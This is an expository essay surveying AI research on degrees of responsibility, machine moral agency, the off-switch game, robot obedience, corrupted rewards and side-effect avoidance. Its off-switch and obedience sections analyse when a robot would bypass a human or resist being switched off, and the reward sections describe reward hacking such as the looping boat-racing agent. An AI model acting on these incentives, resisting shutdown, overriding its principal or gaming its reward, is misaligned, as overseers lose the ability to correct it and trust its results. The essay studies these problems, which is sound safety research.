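When several agents produce an outcome together, asking whether each one caused it often gives an unhelpful answer. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody elected her. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, IJCAI 2003) replaces the yes-or-no question with a number that measures each agent's degree of responsibility.

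They describe a situation with variables and equations. Here each vote is a variable, and an equation makes the candidate the winner if she gets at least six of the eleven votes. A vote is critical if changing it alone would change the result. For a vote that helped cause the result, let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make it critical. The voter's degree of responsibility is

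1 / (k + 1).

In a 6–5 result, every winning vote is critical, so k = 0 and each of the six voters has responsibility 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became critical, so k = 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. These values add up to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second, rather than 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

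Blame also depends on what the agent believed. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs when it acted. For every marksman this is

1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

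The same distinction matters at the junction if we replace the unbreakable norm with an ordinary traffic light. One car goes on green, another runs the red, and they crash. Either driver could have prevented the crash by waiting, so both have responsibility 1, even though only one broke a rule. But if each driver was 99% sure that the other would follow the light, the driver on green expected a crash with probability 0.01 and has blame 0.01, while the one who ran the red has blame 0.99. The norm affects blame only by changing what drivers expect of each other. This is awkward, because a driver who never looks at the lights could end up with little blame unless we use the beliefs he should have had.

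Later IJCAI work has mostly defined an agent's responsibility by whether it had a strategy that could have prevented the outcome. On this view no individual is responsible for the 11–0 result, because no voter could have changed it alone. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls the set of such outcomes the responsibility gap and asks which procedures avoid it. When everyone can see all earlier moves, those procedures are "elected dictatorships", which roughly means that the group's choices eventually leave the decision to one agent. That is a lot for a group to give up to have someone to hold responsible. Chockler and Halpern's fractions avoid the gap without a dictatorship, but they assign some responsibility to people who could not have changed the outcome alone.

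The two approaches can therefore disagree about the same event. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lesperance, AAAI 2026) shows that causal, strategic and combined definitions of responsibility apply to different cases.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) distinguishes forward responsibility, which covers every way events could unfold, from backward responsibility, which covers what did happen. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo et al., 2025) provides algorithms for assessing both kinds, using the same temporal logic as the restraining bolts. An agent that can anticipate responsibility could reject a plan before carrying it out, which is more useful than assigning responsibility afterwards.

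### Where moral judgement belongs

A faulty brake can be responsible for a crash under Chockler and Halpern's definition. Calling a machine responsible in this sense doesn't make it a moral agent, and IJCAI authors disagree about whether machines should make moral judgements at all.

Bryson and Kime, in *Just an Artifact* (IJCAI 2011), argue that people mistakenly see machines as moral agents. People feel obligations toward those they identify with. Humans have long defined themselves by what separates them from other animals, especially language and reason, so they identify with a machine that shows either and expect it to have human motives. Yet Deep Blue, a chess computer that could beat most people, had no representation of power or human society in its program.

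Bryson and Kime argue that the real danger is misuse by the people in control, as with factories or weapons. Their example of good practice is a credit card company whose software flags unusual spending but leaves a human officer to phone the customer. Their psychological explanation doesn't prove that machines lack moral agency, since people can reach a true belief for bad reasons. Their argument depends more on the premise that people design, commission and operate these programs and so remain answerable for them.

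That premise is harder to apply when a system adapts after its release. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) agrees that AI systems are artifacts under their owners' or users' responsibility, but points out that nobody can always predict what an adaptive system will do. She compares four places where a moral decision could be made. "Accountable" here means having to answer for the decision, and "responsible" means being in charge or being the cause.

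| Who or what decides | Example or method | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Supervising an autopilot | The user | The user |
| Regulation | A road that controls the cars on it | Institutions | Institutions |
| An artificial moral agent | A machine that reasons about right and wrong | The system, if it can explain itself | The system |
| Chance | A random choice between two wrongs | Nobody | Nobody |

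Norm synthesis fits the second row of the table. The designer does the moral reasoning in advance, and the cars never face a dilemma. This works at a junction but requires control over the whole environment. An artificial moral agent can act in surroundings no one has arranged, but it needs a ranking of values. In Dignum's example, a car that ranks pleasure highly will tend to protect its passenger, and one that ranks benevolence highly may protect pedestrians. Somebody has to choose or approve that ranking, so the people behind the machine seem to belong in the third row too. Bryson and Kime's view seems stronger here, even if holding only a single developer responsible is too narrow.

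Public opinion may not follow either theory. Dignum cites an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed robots less than humans for acting and more for failing to act.

### When values and norms both change

The methods above treat what people care about as fixed. In Alechina, Logan and Perelli's method, stopping the ambulance always costs 100, and the phone simulation uses the same payoffs throughout. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, the 2026 paper by Ajmeri and colleagues, addresses what to do when members' values and the group's norms both change. It keeps people accountable, and the more autonomous an agent is, the more its user has to answer for.

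The paper describes two ways to restore agreement. An organisation can revise its norms, or members can reflect on their values and perhaps change them. If only the norms change, the organisation may end up trying to satisfy every passing demand, and it may need ever more rigid or complex rules if members never reconsider their values.

Detecting a mismatch is already difficult. A passenger without a mask may reject the rule or may have forgotten it, so one violation is weak evidence of a mismatch. Full compliance can also be misleading, because people may obey a rule out of belief or only out of fear. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that can distinguish these cases. However, current formalisms represent norms as explicit rules, while values have to be inferred from behaviour, and no common framework covers both.

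Rules can also change too slowly or too quickly. A vaccination requirement that outlasts the pandemic loses its purpose, but people can't coordinate around rules that change too quickly. There may also be tipping points at which a slow loss of confidence suddenly leads to mass violation, or a successful norm permanently changes what people value. Nobody yet has a formal account of where these tipping points lie in such systems. The paper proposes studying them with simulations and control theory, but reports no experiments.

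Equilibrium is also a doubtful goal by itself. A society whose members have come to accept an unjust rule would satisfy the definition, and the paper concedes that some rebellion and disobedience may be desirable. The paper proposes influencing members' values as one way to reach agreement. An organisation judged only on alignment could then succeed by persuading people to want whatever its rules already require.

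## Agents with incomplete or mistaken objectives

All the methods described so far need someone to write down what matters, as a penalty, a ranking of norms or a weight for each prohibition. Another group of IJCAI papers assumes that nobody can do this completely. Designers forget some things and measure others badly, so an agent should treat its instructions as evidence of what people want.

### The off-switch game

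An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once someone has turned it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; IJCAI 2017) looks for conditions under which a robot would leave the switch alone.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's payoff equals hers. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

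Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a human who never errs will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 on average by leaving the human able to switch it off.

The general proof is short. Without the human, the robot can get at most the larger of E[U] and 0. With her, it gets E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

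E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

The result also requires the human's choice to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, the robot would learn nothing about its action from being switched off. Waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to bypass her.

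### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e.

This beats acting at once only while e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, with these stakes, a robot that gives the action a probability p above one half of being good should wait only if e is less than 1 − p, so it defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure would bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, and if its confidence is misplaced, nobody would have the chance to correct it.

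Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction means that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow U. The second is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him a big red switch, because his choices would have little to do with whether the car is driving well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

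Keeping the robot permanently unsure can make it less useful. In simulations, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excessive doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot also asks only if the penalty for waiting is small. In the first example, it would stop asking if each question reduced its score by more than 4 points, and at 99% certainty the limit is 0.1 points.

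### The cost of obedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a human who gives a robot a long series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot learns from the orders by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. It then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if she ordered a different one.

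"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and that it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. To do better, it must sometimes disobey, since a robot that always obeys can't outperform the person giving the orders. Less rational people leave more room for improvement, but their orders are also noisier, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

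These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose a taxi is programmed to treat passengers as wanting only short journeys and low fares, and a passenger orders it to take the slower, more expensive coast road for the view. Because that road is worse on both counts, the taxi treats the order as a mistake and takes the motorway.

In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed blind obedience. A designer who is unsure which features people care about should therefore err toward including more of them.

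The robot can also check whether its model of human preferences is missing something. A simple version of the robot assumes the human has whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable. This robot should follow almost any first order, because some set of preferences will usually explain it. In the proposed check, the robot obeys an initial batch of orders and calculates what share it would have followed if each had come first. If the share is well below 100%, its model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a batch of ten orders, the check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

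Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience until then. That seems sensible, though it leaves open how anyone would know when to make the change. Their check catches gaps in the robot's model of what people want only when those gaps make orders look inexplicable, and it assumes that people err in a simple random way.

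### When human and machine know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

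| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user knows only which version she has. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The average payoff over all cases is then 1. The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The user still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0 when asked, but the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4. An assistant that completely shares the user's goals will therefore sometimes act without asking her, even if she is perfectly rational.

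Letting the assistant tell her which code it has solves this problem only if it can communicate everything it has observed. She can then make every decision herself, and the average rises to 2. If the assistant has a limited set of messages, adding one more can change it from always asking to almost never asking.

Giving the user more information can also backfire by making the assistant ask her fewer questions. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the user sees only the first digit, the assistant always asks. When she sees the full number, it asks about only one of two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the extra information allows a better division of labour.

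Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant can always defer to the user if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to if it knows everything she knows. The second case is more troubling for very capable systems. Bypassing the user raises her payoff in these examples, but she can't tell from the outside whether an assistant skipped a question for her benefit or because it misunderstood what she wants.

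### Rewards that are wrong

The evidence in the cases so far has been noisy but not misleading. In a boat-racing game, however, an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned a high score even though it lost every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats such cases as ones where the observed reward differs from the true reward. A shorter version appeared in IJCAI's 2017 track on AI and autonomy.

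"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" adds a corruption function to the usual Markov decision process. In each state, this function turns the true reward, a number between 0 and 1, into the reward the agent observes. The paper measures an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards.

Their first result is an impossibility theorem. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. For example, a household robot may observe the maximum reward when it stands in the shower because the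 water short-circuits its sensor. It cannot tell whether that reward or the lower one it gets for baking cakes is corrupt.

The second result is more surprising. An agent that uses the observed reward purely as evidence of the true one can have nearly the worst possible regret, even when only a few states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 per step. After exploring, the agent settles on whichever reading seems the best sign of true reward, but a corrupt state may be producing that reading, and the agent has nothing to check it against.

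One remedy is to let the agent receive feedback about a state while it is in a different state. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. When at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, observations from five states are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the majority will be correct. Occasional careful evaluations in a laboratory or stories that describe many kinds of situation could meet this condition.

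Watching a human act gives weaker protection, because her actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. This weakness is relevant to the off-switch game, whose framework has agents learn from human actions. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent misperceives the human's actions in one state, concludes that she prefers that state, and stays there.

If no better feedback is available, randomness can help. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of taking the highest. Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt and the threshold is about 0.97. Under the plentiful-reward assumption, at least 3.2% of states qualify. Even if every corrupt state is among them, the agent picks one only about 3.2% of the time, and otherwise earns at least 0.97. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06 per step. The formula is

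regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(share of corrupt states))².

With 10% of states corrupt, the bound rises to 0.53, which is a weak guarantee. The simple version also assumes that an agent can earn high reward by staying in one place. A more general version drops this assumption, but it has to evaluate every fixed policy, which is impractical. The drift penalty in RLHF reflects a similar idea, that an agent shouldn't optimise an unreliable score too hard.

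### Harms the designer left out

A reward can also be correct but incomplete. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), describe a robot that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way, because its reward doesn't account for the rug. Redesigning the reward after each such discovery would mean repeating all the safety tests, so their approach keeps the original reward and has the robot learn a separate penalty for side effects.

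The agent ranks its task above avoiding side effects, whereas the merchant ranked norms above the task. This ranking is workable because the agent has slack, the amount of task performance it may give up to reduce harm. To find the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects, an algorithm solves the task normally, then solves it again with every harmful action disabled. If moving the box across the rug takes 20 seconds and moving it around the rug takes 22, the slack is 2 seconds.

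If no harmless route exists, a person has to set the slack. In those cases, the experiments used 15% of the task's expected cost, because the slack values the algorithm computed when harm was avoidable were mostly within that range. A small slack leaves little room to reduce harm, while a very large one can let the agent abandon its task. The method tolerates some harm for the sake of the task, so it is suitable for minor harms such as a dirty rug, but not for serious injuries. The paper covers only effects that are "undesirable but not prohibitive".

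To learn the penalty, the agent needs feedback, and each kind distorts what it learns:

| Feedback | What the person does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | States the exact penalty for a random action | People can rarely do this |
| Strict approval | Rejects every harmful action | Mild and severe harms look alike |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severe harms | The agent never learns about mild ones |
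| Corrections | Watches the agent and stops it | Needs constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task | Every departure from the demonstration counts as harmful |

The tests used the box task and a driving task in which a car that speeds through a puddle splashes anyone nearby. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced avoidable harm with 500 samples. Demonstrations sometimes failed to do so, no matter how many the agent received, because they contain no information about places the demonstrator never went. When some harm was unavoidable, strict approval did worse because the agent couldn't pick the milder option.

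A program supplied all this feedback, so the tests don't show how well real people would do. The method also works only if the harms depend on something the agent already represents. If nothing in its model distinguishes the rug from the floor, feedback can't teach it to go around the rug. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) suggest that people make small changes to the surroundings instead, and here that could mean rolling up the rug.

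### Limits learned from demonstrations

An ethically bounded agent pursues its goal within limits set by ethical principles. In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) try to learn those limits from examples. The paper appeared in IJCAI's journal track as a five-page summary of an article in an IBM journal.

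Their agent learns two policies. One maximises the score of a game through ordinary RL. For the other, inverse RL infers a reward from demonstrations of acceptable play, and the agent then learns to maximise that reward. A third component, the orchestrator, decides at each step which policy to follow. It is a contextual bandit, a learner that chooses among a few options according to the situation and sees the result only of the option it chose. It maximises

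λ × (inferred reward) + (1 − λ) × (game reward),

counting the expected future value of each. A person sets λ between 0 and 1. Following the demonstrated limits all the time would be simpler, but people who show what to avoid may not be good at winning.

The test was Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns 200 points but the demonstrators avoided it. From 100 demonstrations, inverse RL learned a strongly negative weight for eating ghosts. The score-maximising policy averaged 1,676 points. The limited policy ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, close to the maximum of 1,370 without eating ghosts.

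With λ at 0.215 or below, the combined agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. For moderate values above the threshold, it played for points until the ghosts became edible, switched to the limited policy while they stayed edible, then switched back. An observer can see which policy is active at every step, an advantage over a single policy that mixes both aims. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) later produced the same ghost-avoiding behaviour from written norms about benevolence.

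The method does not guarantee that the agent will respect the limit. The tipping point is also hard to predict, so a small error in λ can reverse the agent's behaviour. A user would have to find a safe value by testing, which does little harm in a game.

The demonstrations were artificial as well. Noothigattu and colleagues trained a player with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten and made it act randomly 3% of the time to imitate human error, so the experiment recovered a rule they had already written down. They also gave inverse RL the number of ghosts eaten as one of only four features. Without that feature, the agent would have had the same problem as the taxi that had no information about scenery.

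The limited policy is not quite a "moral policy" by Knoks and Slavkovik's own standard, though they remark that one might be tempted to call it that. Their standard separates moral reward from the agent's task, but the inferred reward also includes points for eating dots and winning. Demonstrations reflect everything the demonstrator was trying to do, and the learner can't tell which parts were ethical.

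Real demonstrators would also disagree about the limits. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by the person who gave them. Blair, Larson and Law's personal reward models, from the 2025 conference, go further by learning each individual's preferences. In both cases, someone still has to decide whose limits apply when the agent's actions affect several people.
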